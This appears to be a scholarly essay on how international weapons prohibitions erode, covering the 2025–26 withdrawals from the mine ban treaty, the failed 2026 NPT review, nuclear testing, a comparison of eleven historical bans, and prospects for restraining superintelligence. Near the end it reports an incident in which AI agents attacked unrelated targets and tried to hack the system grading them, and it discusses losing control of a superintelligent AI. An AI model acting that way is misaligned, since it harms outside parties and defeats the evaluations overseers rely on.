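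Ryder McKeown's *Norm Regress* (2009) describes the decay of norms as Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle in reverse. Officials who want to revise a norm first win the argument inside their own country, and other governments then borrow their reasoning. McKeown's case is the American treatment of prisoners after 2001, when government lawyers narrowed the definition of torture. If McKeown is right, domestic debate over a norm should be an early sign that the norm will weaken internationally.

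Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argue that a dispute's effect on a norm depends on what the dispute is about. In a dispute over application, all sides accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case, such as using tear gas in a cave. Such disputes can strengthen a norm because they clarify the rule and lead governments to reaffirm it. Disputes over validity, meaning whether the norm is right at all, tend to weaken it.

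Fazal and Gunitsky think a norm can erode slowly through small violations that nobody punishes firmly. Their example is Russia's annexation of Crimea, a single region of Ukraine, which Russia defended by appealing to self-determination. Russia's later invasion of the rest of the country is consistent with their warning. They also think a norm can collapse quickly once powerful states change their minds, as the acceptance of colonial rule did after the Second World War.

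In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) reject most claims that norms have died. They reexamine four supposedly dead norms, those against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the one requiring states to declare war before fighting. They argue that scholars mistakenly treated each norm in isolation and measured its strength by compliance, when norms belong to larger structures of rules that sustain them through long periods of violation. In their view, a norm may become obsolete, be replaced or change its content, but it disappears only when the whole area of life it governed disappears.

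The submarine rule shows why this disagreement matters. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Dönitz had violated the London Protocol, but it did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the British and American navies had also sunk merchant ships without warning. The rule therefore survived as law after six years of protecting very few sailors. Percy and Sandholtz can fairly call that survival, but they count a norm as dead only when it ceases to exist "in any form", and almost every norm would pass that test. Asking whether a weapons ban still stops anyone is more useful.

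### Five countries leave the mine treaty

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined it. That same month, ministers from Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the mine ban treaty, and Finland's prime minister recommended the same in April. According to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members.

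Accounts differ on when the exits took effect. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from a charity that clears mines, places all five in 2026. The treaty's own website, in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Poland*, gives February 1 as one date for Poland. A withdrawal takes effect six months after the UN secretary-general receives it, so the official record, the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, settles the matter:

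| Country | Gave notice | Left the treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

In its notice of withdrawal, reproduced in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), Poland praised the treaty as a vital instrument of disarmament and said it was leaving "with deep regret". But it said enemies might exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". It promised to keep protecting civilians and helping mine victims, and said its values had not changed.

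Finland's withdrawal notice (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025) is much shorter and doesn't name Russia. Finland wanted to be ready for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare" and to have mines among its defenses again. The government said it would still support the treaty's humanitarian goals (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025).

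These statements fall between Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's two kinds of dispute, those over a norm's validity and those over its application. Poland in effect said that the ban was right for most countries but wrong for a neighbor of Russia. It did not call the ban a mistake, so it was hardly attacking the norm's validity. But a government that disputes only how a rule applies normally stays in the treaty and argues its case.

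Panke and Petersohn's theory explains why the five countries left the treaty outright instead of claiming an exception. The treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances" and accepts no reservations, so they had nothing to reinterpret. The theory also predicts that the ban will survive elsewhere, because the five are far weaker than the more than 160 countries that remain. The start of the withdrawals fits McKeown's sequence, since all five governments won large majorities in their own parliaments before they gave notice.

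### Why leave before a war?

Russia never joined the mine treaty, and its neighbors knew that when they signed. Something must explain why they stayed for so long and then left within months of each other. A simple calculation gives one answer. Let *e* be what a government gains each year from membership, including the esteem of its allies and fields without mines. Let *p* be the chance in any year of a war against a neighbor that uses mines, and *L* the harm of having to fight that war without them. Staying is worthwhile when:

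**e ≥ pL**

If *e* is 1 and *L* is 50, a government should stay as long as it estimates the chance of war at 2 percent a year or less. If its estimate rises from 1 to 5 percent, it should leave, even if its view of mines hasn't changed. It should also leave if it decides that mines matter more than it thought, because that raises *L*.

Both things seem to have happened in Finland. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, says in Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) that one reason for leaving was what Ukrainians told Finland about mines and their effect on the fighting.

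The treaty's exit rule gave these governments a reason to hurry. Under Article 20, if a country is at war when its six months' notice runs out, it remains a member until the war ends. This stops a country from dropping the ban when mines would help it most, but it also forces a government that fears an invasion to leave while it is still at peace.

Norway doesn't fit so simple a calculation, because it also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty. Its border is short and in the far north, so its army may need mines less than Finland's does. Norway also championed the ban early and hosted the conference that settled its text, so leaving would probably embarrass it more. The stigma may therefore still restrain a government whose reputation is tied to the ban.

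Poland's notice condemns Russia and Belarus together, but Belarus joined the treaty in 2003 and still belongs to it. Ivanova (2026), in *Eastern Europe, Divided by a Mine Wall*, points out that Belarus is now the only country in its immediate neighborhood to uphold its obligations. Poland's border with Belarus is longer than its border with Russia, and strict reciprocity would not justify mining the border of a state that is keeping the ban. Poland would probably answer that Russian troops invaded Ukraine from Belarus in 2022 and could come the same way again.

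### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was already at war, so on July 17, 2025, it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), the international lawyer Robert Kolb explains the suspension as reciprocity. Russia was using mines that Ukraine had given up, and Ukraine wanted to remove that disadvantage.

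Kolb finds the legal case for suspension weak. The treaty has no clause on suspension. One could argue that the right to leave includes the right to take the milder step of suspending, but then the limits on leaving would also apply, and Ukraine would have to wait until the war ended. Ukraine also cannot claim that Russia broke the treaty, since Russia is not a party to it.

That leaves the general rule that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from a treaty. Ukraine seems to have relied on this rule. Kolb thinks the argument is possible, because Ukraine may have joined on the assumption that it would never face an invader armed with mines. But the conditions are so strict that no international court has found them satisfied since the Vienna Convention codified the rule. It is also hard to argue that states joining a treaty about a weapon of war did not foresee war. Even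 if the argument succeeded, Ukraine would have to consult the other members first, so it could not suspend the treaty at once on its own authority.

Switzerland and a handful of other states objected formally. At a meeting in Geneva in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend, the members declared in their final report that the treaty does not allow suspension and called on Ukraine to keep working within it.

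On Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's theory, this exchange could have strengthened the norm. The members had never ruled on suspension before, and there is now a clear precedent against any other government that tries it. But the ruling did not change what Ukraine does. Researchers for Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual survey, found that Ukraine has been using anti-personnel mines. The other members did not want to punish a country under invasion. Kolb also worries that governments will draw the wrong lesson and avoid such treaties for fear of being trapped in them during a war.

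### How did the other members react?

The members were milder toward the five countries that had left lawfully. Their report expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Some delegations said they understood the security concerns, while others denied that any military use could outweigh the harm mines do. Abramson mentions no penalties.

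Like the states leaving the treaty, the United States moved away from the ban. On December 2, 2025, during the Geneva meeting, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would let American forces use mines anywhere in the world. The United States is not a party to the treaty, so this broke no commitment, but it had been the best example of a non-member that mostly followed the treaty's rules.

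The states leaving the Ottawa Convention are also preparing to make mines. Finland wants to buy a million from domestic companies for about 100 million euros and hopes production will begin in 2028. *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish, 2026) reports that Poland will make anti-personnel mines for the first time since the Cold War and may export some to Ukraine. Lithuania also has plans to make mines. *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Polish and Finnish plans together total millions of mines.

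Finland's plans also show that the ban still has some force against a country that has left it. According to Demokraatti, Finland has to buy mines at home partly because most of its partners remain in the treaty and can't make them for it. Finland destroyed its own stock after joining in 2012, so it must now start again. But buying at home could also spread the weapon, because about half a dozen Finnish companies could make mines, and Mikkonen thinks Poland and the Baltic states might be interested in buying them. A country that makes and sells mines will find it harder to rejoin the treaty than one that has only given notice of withdrawal.

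### What the casualty figures show

Landmine Monitor 2026 counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, 10 percent more than the year before and the highest figure since 2020. About 84 percent were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar had the most casualties, with 1,891, followed by Syria with 1,602.

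The exits do not explain these casualties, because none of the five countries had left before the last days of 2025. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half, mainly because people returned to mined areas after the fall of Assad. Many casualties result from fighting that ended years ago, so they are a poor measure of how governments regard mines today.

The list of new users is a better guide. The Monitor found new mine use by the armed forces of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Of these, only Ukraine belongs to the treaty. Armed groups laid mines in another twelve countries. The treaty also gained Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga. It now has 162 members, four fewer than before the exits, when the total of 166 already included the Marshall Islands and Tonga.

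### Death, local exit or reciprocity?

The norm is still alive, since it binds 162 countries and even the countries that left praise it. Reciprocity explains much of the withdrawal. All five countries that left border Russia, all acted after it invaded Ukraine, and no country without a Russian border has followed. But they were responding to what Russia might do to them rather than to anything it had done to them, and neither Poland nor Finland promised in its notice to return if Russia changed its behavior. The withdrawals are probably best described as a local exit driven by fear.

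Percy and Sandholtz's idea of replacement also fits the five states that chose to leave the mine ban. All five still belong to the older agreement that regulates mines without banning them, and Poland has promised to use any mines in proportion to military need. Mikkonen says that Finland will lay no live mines in peacetime and will know where to find them after a war. These states have replaced a prohibition with regulation, which is roughly where the law stood before the campaign of the 1990s. Regulation may not do much to protect civilians after a war, since even professional armies have often failed to keep track of their minefields.

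The norm has changed for the remaining members too. The mine treaty was supposed to bind its members in all circumstances, even if they were invaded by a neighbor that ignored it. Five governments have now said openly that it cannot, and the other members expressed regret. Those members may conclude that the ban is only for countries that feel safe, as skeptics about norms have long argued.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's third failure

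The nuclear order is under a different kind of strain. Hardly any of the 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty are trying to leave, but they have struggled to agree when they review it, which they do every five years or so. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row, after 2015 and 2022, to agree on a final document. The 2026 conference president wrote four drafts in four weeks and did not put the last one forward for adoption.

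The final dispute was about Iran. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes how a long passage on Iran's breaches of inspection rules and on attacks against its nuclear sites shrank to one paragraph, which included a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The members could not agree even on that. The United States accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. Iran replied that two nuclear-armed countries had attacked it and that the nuclear powers were breaking their promise to disarm.

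The drafts had already lost much of their content. Early versions criticized countries for expanding their arsenals and mentioned promises not to use nuclear weapons first and a successor to New START, the lapsed treaty limiting American and Russian warheads. Later versions dropped all of this, along with every reference to North Korea.

The review conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without an agreed final document, and the treaty survived. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out after the latest failure that the treaty's obligations do not depend on the document. Nobody at the conference argued that more countries should have the bomb. The delegates mostly accused one another of breaking the rules, which is a dispute over how the rules apply.

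Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's theory holds that such a dispute helps a norm only if it clarifies something, and eleven years of review conferences have settled very little. The attacks on Iran may do more damage than the failure to agree on a final document. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most of its members to forgo nuclear weapons on the understanding that this makes them safer. A government that sees two nuclear powers bomb a member that has no nuclear weapons may doubt this, whatever it thinks of Iran's conduct.

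### The norm against nuclear testing

Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945. A 1963 treaty moved most tests underground, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids them all. The 1996 treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, have not. Testing nevertheless almost stopped, so the norm against it, like the norm against nuclear use, is much stronger in practice than in law. In the twenty years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, the only tests were six by North Korea.

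Russia and the United States have both put pressure on the norm against nuclear testing. Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023, saying it was only matching the United States, and promised not to test unless the United States did. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Trump said Russia and China were testing in secret, which both denied.

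Each government thus says that it will test only if the others do. Such a norm can last a long time, but it is vulnerable to mistakes about what the others are doing. Monitoring stations around the world would almost certainly detect a large explosion, but they might miss a very small one deep underground. A very small explosion could also look like a subcritical experiment, which the test ban allows because scientists compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. A government that suspects its rival of cheating may therefore be wrong and have no way to find out.

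Panke and Petersohn's theory suggests that this norm is most likely to weaken where an otherwise precise rule is vague. The test-ban treaty forbids any nuclear explosion but doesn't define one, and countries have disagreed about whether tiny releases of energy count. A country that wanted more freedom could interpret the ban as covering only larger explosions, which would narrow the norm without anyone renouncing it. At the 2026 conference, delegates kept the call for the treaty to enter into force but dropped the language on low-yield and subcritical testing. They may have done so only to save the rest of the text, but the omission left the least clear part of the rule without explicit support.

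### How to tell a breach from decay

Since a norm can outlast many violations, the violations alone do not show whether it is decaying. What governments say and do afterwards is more informative:

| Reaction | What it suggests | Recent example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denial | The violator expects condemnation, so the norm still matters | New mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia |
| Excuse | The violator accepts the norm but claims an exception | Ukraine's suspension |
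| Open justification | The state no longer thinks the norm should bind it | Poland and Finland |
| Imitation | Others have started to treat the norm as optional | The five exits within eight months |
| Silence | Nobody will defend the norm | Not yet visible for mines |

The signs are listed roughly in order of increasing danger, but each can mislead. Thailand accuses Cambodia of laying the new mines, and Cambodia denies it. Both belong to the treaty, and the denial suggests that membership still matters to them. But for years Syria denied using gas while it continued to use it. A denial shows that a government fears condemnation, but that fear may not restrain it.

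A prohibition weakens more when a government openly justifies breaking or leaving it, because other governments can use the same argument. Polskie Radio's *Poland quits Ottawa Convention, cites Russian threat* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski defended Poland's exit from the mine ban treaty by saying that the country could not stay in once its neighbor had begun invading other neighbors. Few countries can say the same, which limits the damage. By contrast, any government could argue that mines are a normal weapon that armies may use with care.

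The five countries that withdrew all face the same threat from Russia, so each might have left without the example of the other four. A withdrawal by a country far from Russia would be much stronger evidence that the norm is decaying, and so would the sale of Finnish or Polish mines to a buyer outside the region.

A prohibition can survive even silence about violations, the most serious sign of decay. Most governments ignored Egypt's use of gas in Yemen in the 1960s, but a generation later they negotiated a complete ban on chemical weapons. Silence about one distant war may only mean that the victims had no powerful allies. It would be more serious if the members of the mine treaty, who expressed regret at five withdrawals in 2025, said nothing about a sixth.

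## Which account fits the historical record best?

Scholars usually support each account with the cases that suit it. Tannenwald studied American restraint with nuclear weapons, Legro the opening of the Second World War, and Coe and Vaynman arms talks in which inspection was the central issue. A fairer test applies all six accounts to the same list of cases, including those that are hard to explain.

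### One question for each account

The list below has eleven cases. In seven of them the prohibition failed, because a state broke it or (with land mines) left the treaty, and in four it held. One question about the situation before the decision gives each account's prediction:

- Stigma predicts restraint if people already widely condemned the forbidden act and the government knew it.
- Retaliation predicts restraint if the enemy was itself holding back and could answer in kind within weeks.
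- Military culture predicts failure if the armed service concerned had built its plans around the forbidden act, and restraint if it disliked or neglected it.
- Utility predicts failure if the weapon offered a large gain over the lawful alternatives, given the state's numbers, the targets and the enemy's protection.
- Verification predicts restraint if others could check compliance without exposing the inspected state to attack. It applies only where a state could hide a breach, since the victims of a gas attack need no inspectors.
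- The number of capable actors predicts restraint if only a few states could build the weapon. It concerns the chance that somebody will break a ban, not which government will, so it applies only to cases that cover every state able to build the weapon.

"Yes" means that the account predicted what happened, and "no" that it predicted the opposite. "Silent" means that the account does not apply, or that the evidence from before the decision is missing or divided. Exceptions that an account's supporters added after learning the outcome do not count.

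| Case | Outcome | Stigma | Retaliation | Military culture | Utility | Verification | Capable actors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas, 1915 | Failed | Silent | Yes | No | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| Gas in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Failed | No | Yes | Silent | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| Submarines, 1939 | Failed | No | No | Yes | No | Silent | Silent |
| City bombing, 1940 | Failed | Silent | No | Yes | No | Silent | Silent |
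| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Held | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| American gas against Japan, 1945 | Held | Yes | No | Silent | No | Silent | Silent |
| Nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam | Held | Yes | No | No | No | Silent | Silent |
| Soviet biological program | Failed | No | Yes | Silent | No | Yes | Silent |
| Iraq's gas, 1980s | Failed | No | Yes | Silent | Yes | Silent | Silent |
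| Blinding lasers | Held | Yes | Silent | Yes | Yes | Silent | Yes |
| Land mine exits, 2025–26 | Failed | No | Yes | Silent | Yes | Silent | Yes |
| **Yes / no / silent** | | **4 / 5 / 2** | **6 / 4 / 1** | **4 / 2 / 5** | **6 / 5 / 0** | **1 / 0 / 10** | **2 / 0 / 9** |

Among the three accounts that make a prediction in at least nine cases, retaliation has the lowest error rate. It is wrong in four cases out of ten, while utility is wrong in five out of eleven. Military culture is wrong in only two out of six, but three of its four correct predictions are for cases that Legro used to argue for the theory. Verification is the account that most often makes no prediction, because nearly all the cases concern the open use of a weapon.

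These scores are not impressive. Guessing "failed" every time would be right in seven of the eleven cases, one more than the utility account. In the ten cases where the retaliation account makes a prediction, the same guess is right in seven and the account in six.

The stigma account does not distinguish bans that held from bans that failed. It predicts restraint in all nine cases where it makes a prediction, because a prohibition seldom exists unless people already condemn the weapon. A more useful version would need the separate measure of a norm's strength that Finnemore and Sikkink call for.

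### Where the accounts disagree

All the predictions that the accounts make about gas in Europe and blinding lasers are correct, so these two cases cannot be used to choose between the accounts. The other nine cases are more informative.

The stigma account poorly explains cases where the victim could not retaliate in kind. Italy and Iraq used gas even though they knew that the world condemned it, as their excuses and denials show. A defender of the account might answer that the norm never covered people whom the attacker thought uncivilized. That exception would explain Ethiopia, but it also wrongly predicts that Americans would gas the Japanese in 1945, when wartime propaganda portrayed them as less than human.

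The American cases favor the stigma account. Japan could not have retaliated very effectively with gas, and neither North Korea nor North Vietnam had a nuclear weapon. American officers expected gas and nuclear weapons to help. The retaliation and utility accounts therefore both predict that the United States would use them, and only the stigma account predicts that it would not. If Soviet retaliation counts as the enemy's own, the retaliation account also predicts restraint in Korea and Vietnam, but the officials who discussed using the bomb seem to have worried more about opinion. The evidence that favors stigma over the other accounts therefore comes from the decisions of a single government.

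Submarine warfare and city bombing best support the military-culture account. Britain and Germany could each retaliate in kind, and in 1939 neither had enough of these weapons to gain much quickly, but both prohibitions failed. The utility account gets these cases wrong only if the weapons' usefulness is judged from outside. Dönitz and the leaders of the RAF expected a great deal from them, and if their expectations count, the utility account is right in eight of the eleven cases. It then makes nearly the same claim as the military-culture account, because the services had taught themselves to expect so much.

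Scharre and Lamberth (2022) offer another explanation for these two failures in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. They argue that the rules on submarines and bombing were too hard to obey in practice. A submarine that surfaces to stop a merchant ship gives up its main protection, and it has no room for the ship's crew. Bombers could not reliably hit a factory and miss the town. This explains why the British and American navies, which had neglected submarine attacks on trade, also ended up making them. It doesn't explain why Germany did so first. Culture seems to determine who breaks an impractical rule and how soon, while the rule's impracticality seems to determine whether anyone still keeps it a year later.

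The military culture theory does not explain the gas attack of 1915, since German officers distrusted gas but tried it when they had no better option in trench warfare.

The Soviet biological program is the only case in which the retaliation and utility accounts make different predictions. The United States had given up its germ weapons and could not have retaliated with them, so the retaliation account predicts that the Soviet Union would break the ban. The utility account does not predict this, because large nuclear arsenals made germ weapons as superfluous for the Soviet Union as for the United States. Arguing that Soviet leaders must have found the weapons useful because they built them would be circular.

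The retaliation and utility accounts are right about land mines, and the stigma account is wrong. Of the cases in the table, this one also comes closest to having a published forecast. In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth noted that Finland and Ukraine had suggested in 2014 that they might leave the mine ban treaty, and thought other countries might decide that goodwill was not worth losing a weapon for defending their borders.

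### Do combinations do better?

The retaliation and military culture accounts combine well because Korea and Vietnam is the only case both get wrong. Under the combined rule, a prohibition fails if the enemy is not holding back or can't quickly retaliate in kind, or if the service concerned has built its plans around the forbidden act. Otherwise it holds. This rule is right in nine of the eleven cases, two more than guessing. Combining utility with military culture gets eight right.

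Replacing culture with Scharre and Lamberth's question of whether the rule was practical to obey also gives nine, so the table cannot show which of the two belongs in the combination.

The rule that fits nine of the eleven cases fails on two cases of American restraint, one in 1945 and the other in Korea and Vietnam. The obvious fix is to add a limited form of stigma, so that a government holds back, even when the rule predicts otherwise, if it expects to lose allies or voters it needs because of condemnation. That fits Truman and Eisenhower well, and 1945 more loosely. But Hitler had a similar reason to restrain his submarines, because he wanted to keep the United States neutral, and that restraint collapsed within weeks. The fix therefore corrects two cases but gets wrong one that the original rule got right. It was also devised after looking at the errors, and with three conditions and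 eleven cases, almost any set of outcomes can be made to fit.

### What published comparisons found

Scharre and Lamberth's survey, the broadest, lists 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules on poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. It records each attempt's year, legal status, type of rule, motive and success, which they define as restraining what states did. By a simple count of the entries, 29 succeeded at least in part, 12 failed, faded or collapsed, and 3 have unknown outcomes.

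Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban's success depends on whether states want it and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and military value matters most. The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof reached much the same view of a weapon's effectiveness in earlier comparisons. A ban is easier to make work if the rule is clear, states are able to obey it, others can see whether they do, and only a few countries need to agree. Scharre and Lamberth write that fear of reprisal, not international condemnation, restrains armies in the heat of war.

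Some scholars doubt that usefulness explains everything. If it did, they argue, far more states would use gas, since even the threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks that restrict their sight and breathing and spoil their aim. If they are right, usefulness doesn't explain why gas went unused in Europe, and its "yes" for that case should be a "no".

Their entries support the finding that legal status hardly matters. Of the seven entries with no binding treaty, six had at least some success, and one, a proposed ban on submarines that states never ratified, failed. The other five outright failures all involved binding rules. However, a tacit understanding that fails tends to leave no document for a scholar to find, so the entries may miss some failures of non-binding rules. The entries also fit their argument that outright bans do better than rules about how to use a weapon, since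 two of the three entries they classify as regulating use failed and the third had mixed results.

Their main conclusion is harder to check, because they did not rate each weapon's military value or how easily others could verify compliance. When classifying outcomes, they also describe three agreements, on missile defenses, intermediate-range missiles and conventional forces in Europe, as having collapsed in a "multipolar world", which assumes that the number of powers was the cause.

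Their results also depend on the unit they count. They call the Biological Weapons Convention generally successful, with exceptions, because most members complied with it. The table above lists the Soviet program as a failure because it covers the conduct of one government. They also list the Hague ban on poison as a success and the Hague ban on gas shells as a failure, though the chlorine attack at Ypres arguably violated the poison ban more clearly than the shell ban.

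In Morrow's statistical analysis of the laws of war, compliance depended most on the issue being regulated. It was about one level lower on a four-level scale for the treatment of civilians than for chemical and biological weapons. The enemy's conduct mattered about as much as the issue when both sides had ratified the treaty, while relative power hardly mattered. Morrow therefore agrees with Scharre and Lamberth that reciprocity is important, but they disagree somewhat about law. Scharre and Lamberth find that binding rules do no better than informal ones, while Morrow finds that each side responds more strongly to the other's conduct when they share a treaty.

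Morrow found little sign of moral restraint. Democracies that had not ratified a treaty had the worst record of any group, partly because of their bombing campaigns. Given that pattern, the United States, which had still not ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1945, would have been unlikely to refrain from using gas. Morrow also identified four pairs of enemies whose conduct on an issue was furthest from the model's predictions. One was Britain and Germany in the gas war that began in 1915. In the other three, one side behaved much better than its enemy, but Morrow thinks the better-behaved side lacked the means or a reason to retaliate. He concludes that one-sided moral restraint is very rare.

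This method would miss the restraint that Tannenwald describes. If a state with nuclear weapons doesn't use them against an enemy that has none, neither side commits a violation, and the case looks like mutual compliance. Morrow concedes that when both sides comply, the data cannot show whether reciprocity or self-restraint is the reason.

The verification account does far better in comparisons of peacetime limits. The trade-off between transparency and security affected all three rivalries that Coe and Vaynman chose to study, which together make up almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Vaynman and Volpe found broad support across their 29 cases, though they count several as neutral, including early firearms, torpedoes and hypersonic vehicles, because they could not isolate the effect of the technology. They measure whether states could design an agreement, not how long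 it lasted. The evidence also comes largely from nuclear arms control. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), more than a dozen nuclear agreements have required verification, but the only other major arms agreements since 1945 to require it are the Chemical Weapons Convention and the abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

### Limits of the comparison

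Eleven cases are few, and they are not independent. Four come from the Second World War, and the United States made the decision, or a large part of it, in most of the cases where a ban held. Changing one cell in the table could give the utility account as many errors as the retaliation account, or put the retaliation account further ahead.

Whoever fills in such a table already knows how each case ended, which can influence the entries. For example, it is easy to conclude that the German navy was devoted to the submarine once one knows that a German submarine sank the *Athenia*. It would be better to have some historians describe each situation without its outcome and others make the predictions, but any historian would already know the outcome of the Second World War.

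The success of a weapons prohibition can also change over time. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth reasonably called the mine ban generally successful and the limits on American and Russian nuclear forces successful. Since then, five countries have left the mine treaty, and New START, which set those nuclear limits, has expired.

Several causes are usually present at once. The retaliation and utility accounts make the same prediction in nine of the ten cases where both make one, because an enemy without gas usually has no masks either. Scholars could tell the two accounts apart only with cases in which the enemy was well protected but unable to retaliate, or able to retaliate but unprotected.

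The most serious gap is the bans that nobody attempted. Vaynman and Volpe did more than most to avoid it by listing every technology that states have used as a weapon or a weapon platform and then looking for agreements. They left out technologies such as microprocessors, propulsion and communications because states had little to gain from limiting them, even though including them would have seemed to support their theory. Lists of attempted bans, including the one above, leave out far more. If governments mostly propose bans on weapons they can spare, many useful weapons never reach the list, and usefulness's score of six out of eleven is too low.

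## What do these accounts predict about restraint on advanced AI?

Some researchers want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nobody has built it yet, so the ban would cover development, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. The technology is also dual use. A model that can find weaknesses in software helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them, and companies train it on the same chips as a model for writing emails.

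A rule against AI vastly more capable than people is hard to state precisely, because no obvious threshold marks when a model becomes that capable. A chemical weapon such as a gas shell is easy to recognize. Most proposals for AI therefore limit something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work a limit should cover. They would rather restrict some harmless work than miss some that speeds up AI. The simplest definition would cover everything AI companies do, but it would also restrict AI safety research.

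Company leaders have backed a slower pace of development, which is weaker than a ban. The four biggest AI labs endorsed it within nine hours of one another in September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that pacing does not mean halting.

### Stigma without victims

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public firmly supports it and most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates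 and the two most cited scientists of all time.

The institute also polled 2,000 American adults. About 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favored fast, unregulated development. A campaign organizer commissioned the poll, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. As with the surveys on nuclear strikes, support might differ if the question included a tradeoff, such as a delayed cancer treatment.

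The stigma account predicts little restraint at present. Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms spread best when they concern bodily harm with a short, direct cause. The gas attacks at Ypres and the bombing of Hiroshima caused such harm, but superintelligence has no victims, and more than a billion people use ordinary AI. Stigma also needs a clear line between what is allowed and what is prohibited. Schelling thought "no nuclear weapons" worked because enemies could not argue about what it meant, but people could easily disagree about whether a model is superintelligent.

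The nearest thing to a warning shot is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The incident helped convince him that AI development should slow down, but he concedes that it is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. It seems to have alarmed people in the industry without causing much public revulsion.

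A stigma can begin before there are victims, and the industry concerned can help create it. Chemical manufacturers helped to stigmatize gas with their scare campaign of the 1920s. AI companies also publicize how powerful their products are, and their critics accuse them of hype. But AI may be harder to stigmatize because, unlike poison gas, it is useful to many voters.

### What if cheating wins, or ruins everyone?

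Reciprocity works only if the victim of a breach can still respond. If the first state to build superintelligence could permanently disarm its rivals, the threat of later punishment could not deter it, just as it could not deter an army from gassing people who have no gas. Cheating would then be more attractive to a state that gave more weight to future gains, because its advantage would last.

But the builder might lose control of the AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, alliances and every other source of strength. If cheating is likely to ruin the cheater, a government that understands this has its own reason to hold back.

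A simple example shows how strongly restraint depends on the risk of disaster. Suppose each of two states values joint restraint at 30, building superintelligence first and controlling it at 50, and seeing its rival do so at 10. Each project has a chance *p* of causing a disaster, which both states value at 0.

If the rival holds back, building is worth 50(1 − *p*). Restraint is therefore better when:

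30 > 50(1 − *p*), or ***p* > 40 percent**

If the rival builds, holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*). Joining the race gives an even chance of 50 or 10, which averages 30, but only if both projects avoid disaster. Restraint is therefore better when:

10(1 − *p*) > 30(1 − *p*)², or ***p* > 67 percent**

Both states build below 40 percent, and neither builds above 67 percent. Between those figures, each state does what it expects the other to do. A government convinced of the danger may still build if it thinks its rival is unconvinced.

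If both states value the disaster at −100 instead of 0, the thresholds fall sharply, to about 13 and 15 percent. These payoffs are invented, but the general result does not depend on the exact numbers. The worse governments think the disaster would be, the smaller the risk that persuades them to stop. Good evidence about the danger could therefore restrain a government that no threat would deter, provided each government also knows that the other believes the evidence.

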